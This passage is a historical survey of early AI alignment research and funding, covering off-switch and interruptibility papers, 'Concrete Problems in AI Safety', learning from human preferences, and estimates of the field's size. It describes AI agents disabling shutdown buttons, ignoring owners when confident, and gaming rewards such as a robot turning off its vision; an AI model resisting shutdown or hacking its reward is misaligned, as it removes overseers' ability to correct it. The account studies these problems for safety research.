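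This changes what the person should do. Someone making coffee alone takes the quickest route, but in front of a robot that will make it tomorrow, they might open the cupboard slowly and point at the beans. The older method assumes that the person always acts as if alone. The group proved that the best behaviour in its game can differ from the best way of doing the task alone. It also proved that the robot's current probabilities for the person's possible goals contain all the information it needs from what it has watched the person do.

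The group then applied the idea to the off switch, the problem that had defeated the scoring rules in "Corrigibility". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has a plan. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. It can act at once, or announce the plan and give the owner time to switch it off. If the owner stops only bad plans, the expected values are:

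- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- announce the plan and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

"The Off-Switch Game", a paper Stuart Russell co-wrote, describes a robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch working and wait for the owner's decision, because that decision gives it information about what the owner wants. The agent MIRI had studied had no such reason, since it knew exactly what it was maximising and being switched off could only hinder it.

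The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99% sure that the plan is good, and its owner mistakenly stops 2% of good plans. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and waiting is worth only 0.99 × 0.98 × 10 ≈ 9.7, so the robot does better by ignoring its owner. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but a robot that is confident about the wrong goal will also ignore its owner. The method therefore depends on the robot staying uncertain for as long as it might be wrong, and nobody had shown how to guarantee that.

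Owain Evans, a postdoctoral researcher at FHI, worked on another weakness in learning goals from behaviour. The usual algorithms assume that people choose the best available action. If someone put off a tax return for six weeks, such an algorithm would infer that they did not much mind paying a fine. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for procrastination, ignorance and bad planning, and intended to compare their inferences with what people said about their own preferences. This is difficult because almost any choice could reflect either an odd preference or a mistake. Behaviour alone does not show which, so the algorithms also need some theory of how people make mistakes. FLI recommended $227,212 for the project, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016).

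Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, asked what to do when an AI makes too many decisions for anybody to check. A person could approve every action, which is safe but slow, or the system could pursue a goal with no oversight, which is fast but dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed a compromise in which the system would predict what its operator would have done if asked, and then do that. But the system might predict wrongly, and the operator might not understand the subject well enough to give a useful answer. The Future of Life Institute recommended $50,000 for the work, according to its *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. That was less than the $76,318 it recommended for a doctoral student's study of taxes in an automated economy.

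### Proof, experience and caution

FLI also funded people who disagreed about method. Ramana Kumar's project tried to turn MIRI's proofs about systems that trust their successors into working software. Bas Steunebrink dismissed that whole approach in his summary, writing that proofs about self-improving machines run into paradoxes and depend on unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all". His alternative was a system that changes itself in small, reversible steps and keeps a change only after experience has shown that it works. The researchers would put the system under pressure as it grew and test whether it still kept to the limits they had set. FLI recommended $196,650 for the project, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016).

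Steunebrink had a point about the assumptions, because MIRI's results were about idealised reasoners. But researchers can test a system under pressure only while they can still control it, and good behaviour then is weak evidence of how it will behave once they cannot.

Daniel Weld, at the University of Washington, studied planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Such a program ignores any harm its actions cause unless someone has programmed it to avoid that harm. Weld wanted to give it social norms that it would never knowingly break, and FLI recommended $200,000 for the work, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* (2016). The problem is similar to that of the robot vacuum cleaner, but the summary is about the planning algorithms of the time, so the table lists the project as work on present systems.

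Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of AAAI, worked on what he called "unknown unknowns". A program trained to recognise ten kinds of object will usually classify an object of an eleventh kind as one of the ten. Dietterich's team proposed adding an anomaly detector, which measures how much a new case differs from the training data. When a case looks too unfamiliar, the system acts cautiously or asks a person for help. Any future AI would probably need something like this, but an anomaly detector would not help with a system that has the wrong goal in familiar circumstances, the case that worried MIRI and Russell.

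Russell, Evans, Steunebrink and Christiano were due to receive a total of $816,589, about half of what MIRI spent in 2015, and some of that money had to last three years. Still, it could pay for full-time work. Spread over three years, Russell's award would come to about $114,000 a year, enough for one or perhaps two graduate students. Most of the projects were due to start by September 2015, so Soares's claim in August that no academic worked on alignment full time may have been true then but no longer true a few months later.

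### What the awards achieved

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the awards a year and a half after the projects began. It avoided naming most projects, so as not to damage reputations, but sorted many of them into groups:

| Awards | Open Philanthropy's view |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
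| 6 | Policy and strategy projects that it probably would not have funded; at least some might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, who might well have done similar work anyway |
| 2 | Went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme for gifted school students; likely to be valuable |

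These groups cover 29 of the 37 awards, and Open Philanthropy did not classify the rest. It had little confidence in its judgements of the nine promising projects and the six on policy, because it had not studied them in depth. Its main reviewer, Daniel Dewey, had also helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication, so the review was not independent. Even so, Open Philanthropy judged only 13 research awards clearly worthwhile, about a third of the total.

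Open Philanthropy also tried to assess what its contribution had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, though FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. Based on their first-year reports, six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had sat on the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten of them advanced past the first round, and four won awards.

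Open Philanthropy repeated FLI's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or attended. The first figure is too high if it refers to the 43 publications on FLI's page, because that list includes preprints, working papers and a technical report from 2013, two years before the competition. Six entries, including the paper on logical induction, have authors at MIRI. Another is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which MIRI and FHI also claimed.

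The papers also vary widely in their relevance to alignment. The three listed for Russell's project include the one that introduced the two-player game, but also one on making a standard search method more efficient. Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford contributed four papers on probabilistic inference, covering subjects such as hash functions and model counting. These fit Ermon's proposal for reasoning software with guaranteed accuracy, a project Open Philanthropy had praised in 2015. But a group working on probabilistic inference would write papers like these even with no interest in smarter-than-human AI.

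By 2017, Open Philanthropy's main worry had become that researchers might describe a proposal as safety work and then carry on with what they would have done anyway. It gave no examples and no estimate of how common this was. FLI had tried to prevent this by saying that good candidates for its grants would generally not be good candidates for government or corporate money. But near-term work was eligible, so applicants could often truthfully describe existing research in FLI's terms. Counting all 37 awards as new alignment work would therefore exaggerate how much the competition added.

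Some of the competition's benefits were indirect. Jacob Steinhardt used its support to organise a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's largest conferences in June 2016. Russell lobbied for the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, to put language like FLI's into one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics of his standing might have more influence over government funders than it had thought.

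The awards were a poor basis for a lasting research group. FLI had to issue each multi-year award as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan their work, hire people and get their universities' approval. The technical awards all funded projects rather than a programme, in Bensinger's terms. The one new centre is a partial exception. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the money was for "policy and technical research", but the summary FLI published describes only policy and strategy.

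### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The first academic programme on technical alignment, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, opened at Berkeley in August 2016, led by Russell. Kumar reports that Open Philanthropy gave it over $5.5 million. The grant was about 16 times Russell's FLI award and nearly 80% of what FLI had announced for all 37 teams. It covered five years, so it came to about $1.1 million a year, two thirds of what MIRI had spent in 2015.

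When the centre began, Russell's fellow investigators included Pieter Abbeel and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh at Michigan. Selman had chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, and both he and Wellman had won FLI awards, though not for technical alignment. All seven professors already had other work and were unlikely to work on alignment full time, so the centre would depend on students and postdoctoral researchers. About 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates at Berkeley had already taken a course on human-compatible AI that spring, and they kept meeting every week afterwards.

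Donors now had a second technical group to support. It mainly studied how machines can learn what people want, a subject on which MIRI had done little work.

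## What were the industrial laboratories doing?

Companies had far more money for AI research than Berkeley or MIRI. In August 2015 Soares wrote on MIRI's blog that companies often did safety research, but that the major industry groups were not doing MIRI's type of work. They were trying to make deep networks more transparent, reduce their error rates and improve their calibration, so that a system is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident.

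Soares was reporting what people in industry had told him. Some said MIRI's questions were very important but that they weren't working on them. Others thought the tools MIRI wanted were impossible to build, or didn't see why anyone needed them. All asked him to tell them if he found answers. Conversations like these are better evidence about ordinary research groups than about confidential work, and Google had at least one confidential arrangement for long-term AI.

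### The DeepMind ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board. The public learned of the board only through a leak, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, told the newspaper that as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board.

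The board was meant for the long term. 9to5Google, summarising a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that a contract gave the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) that DeepMind might create. Nature World News reported that DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said in 2016 that the board would focus on general-purpose learning systems and that the risks were decades away. A year later he spoke of 10 to 30 years, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*.

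DeepMind would not say who sat on the board or what they discussed. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2016 that the board had begun its work and was mainly educating its members, with nothing major to announce yet. Bostrom defended the silence, telling The Guardian that for long-term issues, doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly. The board shows that DeepMind's founders took the long-term risk seriously enough to bargain over it. But its job was oversight, so it is not evidence that anyone at DeepMind was doing technical alignment research.

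### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. Altman had written that February that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of AI safety*).

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The founders warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". They proposed a leading laboratory that had no need to make money and would publish its work, share its patents and spread the benefits of AI widely. They did not mention a safety team or alignment research. In the copy that FLI posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), AI should be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", but the wording has since changed,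 and the version now on OpenAI's website reads only "as possible".

Altman was more specific in private. In an email to Musk on 20 November 2015, which OpenAI later published, he said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Like DeepMind's board, the rule was meant to control what the laboratory released, and it did not address how to make the technology safe.

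Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's announcement was to attract top talent, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He also wanted a bigger funding figure than $100 million, which he thought would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The founders announced commitments of $1 billion, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Popular Science's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Continues To Poach Talent* reported that most of their recruits specialised in deep learning. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) described OpenAI's explicit goal as creating superintelligence with safeguards, but the founders had not put it that way in 2015.

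### Interrupting a robot

Google researchers published two papers on safety in June 2016. One of them, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, examined how people could keep interrupting a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards by trial and error, without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote it with Armstrong, who gave FHI and MIRI as his affiliations. In a University of Oxford announcement, Orseau called their collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research", which suggests that DeepMind had done little safety research before.

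In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it spends going out, the two jobs are worth:

- sort boxes indoors: 0.6
- fetch boxes from outside: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers set the rewards to make it fetch boxes. A more capable system might learn to disable the shutdown button for the same reason.

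Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions, instead of as something that happens in its environment. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by the best thing the robot could do next, even if it then does something else. The robot still values going outside at 1, because it could have fetched the box if nobody had overridden it. Another method, Sarsa, uses whatever the robot actually does next, so the shutdowns pull the value down to 0.5. They proved that Q-learning is already safe in this sense, and that Sarsa can be made safe with a simple change, which is to use the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

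The proofs require the override to fail sometimes, because a robot that people always interrupted in the same place would never learn what happens there. Under one schedule proven sufficient, the chance of failure after *t* steps is *c* ÷ log *t*, where the designers choose *c*. With *c* = 1, the override fails about 14% of the time after a thousand steps and 7% after a million. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

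Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an idealised agent, too powerful for any computer to run, can be made safely interruptible in environments without chance events. They offered this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The agent in "Corrigibility" disabled its shutdown button because it expected people to press it. Orseau and Armstrong's agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has nothing to gain by disabling the button, but also no reason to keep it working. They didn't know whether every learning method could be made safely interruptible, and they assumed that the designers had already written a correct reward, which was the problem Russell's group was trying to solve.

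### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The other paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), was a research agenda on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's own deep learning group, and one at OpenAI. The other two were Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate its five problems.

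| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Turn off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone, because it cannot ask people about every object |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

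Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly specified goal, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again. Oversight becomes a problem when people can judge the robot's actions but it isn't practical to do so often enough. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the goal is right.

None of these is easy to fix. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A penalty for any change at all would make the robot stop people from changing things too. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box can cause harm by suddenly doing nothing.

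Another idea was to penalise the robot for having influence, using an existing measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit on that measure, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty might even lead the robot to destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. Armstrong and Levinstein had been working on the same problem at Oxford, under the name "low impact".

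Amodei and colleagues chose everyday examples because they thought that discussions of superintelligent agents with the wrong goals often became speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study the same faults in modern systems. A student could put a simulated robot in a room with a vase and count how often the robot broke it. This was much closer to ordinary machine learning than proving theorems about an idealised reasoner. Amodei and colleagues also expected the problems to get worse as systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated settings and acted with less supervision.

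The approach had a drawback, since a method that stops a simple robot from gaming its reward may fail on a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, was more optimistic and called the agenda a milestone relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as commonly cited, but uses real cases to look for aspects of the problems that the original framework handles poorly.

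### Staff at the end of 2016

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, soon joined DeepMind. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired her, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group, and that it was unclear when the group had formed. Leike came from FHI. According to the institute, he had worked there on a joint project with OpenAI and DeepMind about what a system should do when nobody is available to reward it.

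The best estimate of company staffing comes from AI Impacts' guest post *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It put DeepMind's technical safety group at three to four full-time equivalents at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. It estimated that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5", without making clear whether that meant each or both together. The total for the three laboratories was therefore between 3.5 and 7 full-time equivalents, compared with seven research fellows at MIRI.

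These numbers are anecdotal. The DeepMind figure came from informal information about hiring, which the company had not confirmed, and the rest came from conversations with researchers inside and outside the companies. The DeepMind figure fits the known names, since Orseau and the three recruits make four people. It is easy to confuse with a separate Nature World News report that Google had three to four people working on ethics and policy.

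The count covers only people who saw their work as AI safety, so it leaves out most of the research on transparency and error rates that Soares had described. It also overstates how much the field gained, because several of the companies' researchers had moved from MIRI, FLI or FHI. For the same reason, AI Impacts, which assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000, warned that spending had grown faster than output.

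There is no comparable evidence of alignment teams at Microsoft, Facebook or Baidu. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz had chaired the AAAI panel and funded AI100, but neither was a Microsoft research team. In September 2016 Microsoft and Facebook, but not Baidu, joined DeepMind, Amazon and IBM in founding the Partnership on AI, an industry body meant to promote good practice. A year later Quartz reported that it had done little. Facebook's Yann LeCun had signed FLI's open letter, but in July 2017 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called talk of "doomsday scenarios" irresponsible, according to Timelines Wiki.

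Company teams have since become central to alignment research. Google DeepMind now has a director of AI safety and alignment. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which Timelines Wiki lists among the new AI safety organisations of 2021.

### Learning from comparisons

In June 2017 Amodei and Christiano, both by then at OpenAI, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Leike, Shane Legg and others at DeepMind. They wanted to train systems on tasks for which nobody can write down a reward, such as scrambling an egg. People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define or demonstrate it.

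Three steps run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and tries to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network adjusts the predicted rewards to fit the choices people have made so far.

If the network gives two clips total rewards of *A* and *B*, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability *e*^*A* ÷ (*e*^*A* + *e*^*B*). Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give about 73%. The calculation also includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the prediction to about 71%. If people keep choosing the second clip, the network raises its reward for what happens in that clip.

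People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to ordinary training with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In *Q\*bert* the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. For the Atari games, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

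The experiments also produced a case of reward hacking. In one test, a program replaced the human judges. It based its comparisons on the game's true score and made them all at the start of training. An agent trained this way on *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play endlessly. The paper concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

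"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" described its method as a special case of the two-player game that Russell's group had proposed, one where the person can only state preferences. It was the first evidence that learning from preferences could work at reasonable cost in modern deep learning systems. But the method depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad, which may not be possible when they don't understand what a system is doing. Christiano's FLI project had run into the same difficulty.

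### Was Soares right about industry?

He probably was in August 2015, when OpenAI did not exist yet and Google's two safety papers were ten months away. AI Impacts dates only the beginnings of industry involvement to that year. DeepMind may have had unpublished work, since nobody outside the company knew when its safety group had started.

Soares's general description of companies' safety research was out of date within a year. Google Brain researchers had put specifying goals and avoiding side effects on their agenda, and both were alignment problems by MIRI's own definition. Orseau's work, which included theorems about an agent that no computer could run, was even closer to MIRI's. He had co-written a paper on the flaws of idealised agents in 2011, so DeepMind had at least one researcher with relevant interests. But none of the three papers addressed MIRI's questions about the diamond machine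 or trustworthy successors, so Soares's narrower point, that companies were not working on MIRI's own problems, held up better.

Less had changed for donors, who could not fund a team inside Google. OpenAI did accept donations, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in March 2017. AI Impacts estimated that a few months before the grant, OpenAI had the equivalent of at most one and a half people working on safety.

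## How much money and how many people were involved?

The estimate of company staff came from a wider estimate of the whole field's size. Sebastian Farquhar wrote it for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in Oxford, and AI Impacts republished it in February 2017. It covers organisations explicitly trying to stop superintelligent machines from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Farquhar estimated that they spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

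| Spending in $ millions | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical work at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical work at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

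The 2017 total in the table is lower than Farquhar's forecast mainly because it leaves out the Center for Applied Rationality. Adding the $1 million he assumed for the centre elsewhere brings the total to about $10.1 million. He did not explain the remaining $400,000 difference. The table merges three of his categories because he seems to have switched the figures for ethics and outreach. He shows outreach jumping to $1.1 million in 2017, but most of that money was for new ethics programmes at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon.

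In 2014, MIRI and FHI had almost all the money. Farquhar counted MIRI's whole budget as technical work and FHI's as strategy. But MIRI's budget also covered administration and fundraising. Armstrong and others did technical work at FHI, so the zeros for universities in 2014 and 2015 are too low. By Farquhar's figures, technical work's share of the total rose from 54% in 2014 to 72% in 2015, then stayed about the same in 2016. He thought strategy and outreach had lagged because it was less clear how to train people for them.

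### How Farquhar made the estimates

Farquhar included a project if it described itself as AI safety work or if people in the field told him it was. When an organisation also did other work, he estimated the AI safety share from its mix of projects. He wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but his data cover only about 33. The data have 45 entries, several of which are separate grants to the same university.

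He also assumed that FLI's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, because universities take months to release funds. Daniel Weld's $200,000 award, for example, counts as $74,000 in 2016 and $62,000 in 2017. This assumption is the main reason his estimate of university spending jumps from nothing to $1.22 million. Most of the projects were due to start by September 2015, so the real increase was probably more gradual. FLI had announced about $5.5 million in awards, excluding the policy centre. If grantees had spent a tenth of that in 2015, the field's total for the year would have been 17% higher.

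The company figures are the weakest. Farquhar had no budgets to work from, so he took the headcounts he had gathered in conversations and multiplied them by $300,000, a loose guess at what one researcher cost, including overheads and computing. Dividing by the same number recovers the headcounts:

- 2015: $0.70 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 2.3 people
- 2016: $1.60 million ÷ $300,000 ≈ 5.3 people

Company "spending" is therefore a guess at headcount, converted to dollars, and adds no evidence about the headcount. If each researcher actually cost $600,000, the 2016 figure would double to $3.2 million for the same amount of research.

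The headcounts behind Farquhar's spending estimates are doubtful too. He put DeepMind's spending in 2016 at $1 million, enough to employ more than three people for the full year, although most of them arrived at the end of the year. His 2015 figure includes $150,000 for OpenAI, enough to employ one person for six months, but OpenAI only began that December.

These guesses strongly affect the growth rate. Total spending rose by $1.53 million between 2014 and 2015, and companies and MIRI each accounted for $700,000 of the increase. Excluding the companies, spending rose by 47% instead of 87%.

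FLI funded Farquhar's research, and CEA had also received an FLI grant. This might have biased him in either direction, since a small total would make the field look neglected and a fast-growing one would make FLI's grants look successful.

The totals also include much that was not long-term alignment research. Many of FLI's technical awards funded research on existing systems. Only about $430,000 of the $1.22 million at universities in 2016 went to the new centre at Berkeley and FLI's projects on highly capable AI. Adding all the technical spending at companies and nonprofits gives at most $3.9 million for technical alignment that year, about 60% of Farquhar's total.

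The total can depend even more on what is counted. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017 was nearly three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field that year, but he had estimated OpenAI's safety work at only $450,000.

### Compared with the rest of AI

In 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $194.58 million on "Information and Intelligent Systems", the part of its computer science budget that includes AI, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. Farquhar's total for the same year was $3.28 million, about 1.7% of that amount.

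AI safety's share of all AI research was certainly much lower than this, because the NSF is one agency in one country, while Farquhar's total covers the whole world and includes companies. But only one of the three NSF programmes in that budget, Robust Intelligence, is mainly about AI. If it received a third of the money, its budget was about $65 million, and AI safety spending was 5% as large.

Investors put about $5 billion into AI start-ups in 2016, roughly 760 times the $6.56 million spent on AI safety that year. They made 658 deals worth an average of about $7.6 million, so the average deal was larger than the AI safety field's annual spending.

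But the $5 billion does not measure research spending. It includes investment in companies that apply existing AI to advertising or health care. Start-ups also spend investors' money on sales and offices, and often spread their spending over several years. The figure leaves out what Google, Facebook and other large companies spent on their own laboratories.

These measures are more useful for showing trends. NeurIPS (2025) gives the attendance at its conference for the same years:

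| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety spending | $1.75 million | $3.28 million | $6.56 million |
| As a percentage of the NSF budget | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2,581 | 3,852 | 5,231 |
| AI safety spending per attendee | $678 | $852 | $1,254 |

Attendance doubled in two years, while AI safety spending nearly quadrupled. In 2016, investment in AI start-ups rose by about 60%, while AI safety spending doubled. AI safety was growing faster than AI by these measures, but it started from a very low level, and the safety spending figures depend partly on Farquhar's guesses about companies.

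### Counting people

In Farquhar's accounts, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing any more work. Headcounts avoid this problem, but those from the time cover only parts of the field. For technical alignment at the end of 2016, they suggest roughly:

- MIRI: 7 research fellows
- DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain: 3.5 to 7 full-time equivalents
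- universities other than FHI: at most about 7, if the $430,000 paid for graduate students at $60,000 or more each

This comes to about 20 people, plus a few at FHI. At the end of 2015, MIRI had six researchers and the companies had perhaps two, so the total was probably about ten.

Later recollections are slightly higher. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017, according to Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that "a few dozen" people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, a count that also includes people working on strategy and policy.

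McAleese also estimated the field's past size by listing organisations, estimating how many safety researchers each had in 2022, and assuming that each had grown linearly from zero in its founding year. DeepMind had about 20 in 2022 and McAleese dated its founding to 2012, so this method gives it six in 2015, probably several times the real number.

For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese used a simpler method, in which every organisation had always had its 2025 staff. DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. Applying the two methods to McAleese's lists gives very different totals:

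| Technical researchers | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up staff known at the time | about 10 | about 20 |
| McAleese's 2022 method | 22 | 25 |
| McAleese's 2025 method | 56 | 108 |

The 2025 method nearly doubles the estimated size of the field in 2016 because McAleese dates five groups to that year and counts each at its full 2025 staff size. One of them is Truthful AI, which Owain Evans runs, but in 2016 Evans was still a researcher at FHI, which is also on the list.

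Someone who had been around the field in 2015 told McAleese that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that the 2015 figure was too high and explained that the method ignored growth after an organisation's founding. He suggested returning to something like the straight-line method, but noted it would be inaccurate for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

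*AI Watch*, Rice's website tracking people and organisations in the AI safety community, lists 257 positions that began in 2014, 359 in 2015 and 627 in 2016. These numbers are far too high to use as counts of alignment researchers, because they include OpenAI's general staff and people like Stephen Hawking, and because one person can hold several positions. Paul Christiano, for example, is linked to ten organisations. Rice had not categorised 8,928 of the site's 9,061 positions by subject, and had labelled only 49 as technical research.

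### Counting papers

The most careful count of publications begins in 2016. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) covers research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. It excludes papers that researchers would probably have written without any concern about such AI. It counts about 360 papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with some focus on safety, including work on strategy and policy as well as technical work.

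That five-year total is smaller than the 403 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2015 alone, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Brief review NIPS 2015*. In 2019, NeurIPS accepted 1,427 papers, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics*. Riedel and Deibel counted 92 technical safety papers from that year, about 6% as many, including papers from outside the 17 organisations. This percentage doesn't measure safety's share of AI research, because the 92 papers appeared in many places and NeurIPS is only one of several large conferences.

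In the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the number of technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but Riedel and Deibel could not say whether research output had really fallen. The database also favoured organisations known for safety work. In the discussion of it, a researcher pointed out that it listed a paper by Dan Hendrycks with DeepMind co-authors but not a more widely cited paper of his from the same year without them.

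Riedel and Deibel did not aim for complete coverage of papers from before 2016, because older papers took too much work to find and organisations' records were often incomplete. The best available comparison for 2014 is that MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports, while NeurIPS accepted 411 papers. Even this comparison favours MIRI, since some of its reports were never peer reviewed.

The literature is far larger now. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its author started with about 350 known papers, collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude pick out those that were clearly about AI safety. The author thought most of the papers in the database were not substantive. In 2025 alone, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers, more than the entire database contains.

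### The field today

McAleese estimated that about 280 people were doing technical AI safety research full time in 2022, with a range of 99 to 558, and about 90 were doing other AI safety work. His 2025 estimates were about 600 people in technical research and 500 in other safety work.

Published estimates for 2026 are partial and less detailed. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in March that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, produced the count by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It defined safety broadly, including work on keeping AI tools secure and protecting users' mental health. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but would not give their own. Glass.ai found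 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times as many as McAleese had listed there in 2025, and its broader definition may explain much of the gap.

Qureshi (2026) estimated in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that a few thousand people were working on the most important challenges from AI. Todd was confident that the number working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. The whole field was mapped in spring 2026 for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS was expected to publish the staff and spending figures later that year, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026).

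Whether AI safety has also grown as a share of AI research is harder to tell. Todd's estimates of technical researchers are about 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022, much lower than McAleese's for 2022, so the two series need separate comparisons with NeurIPS attendance:

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
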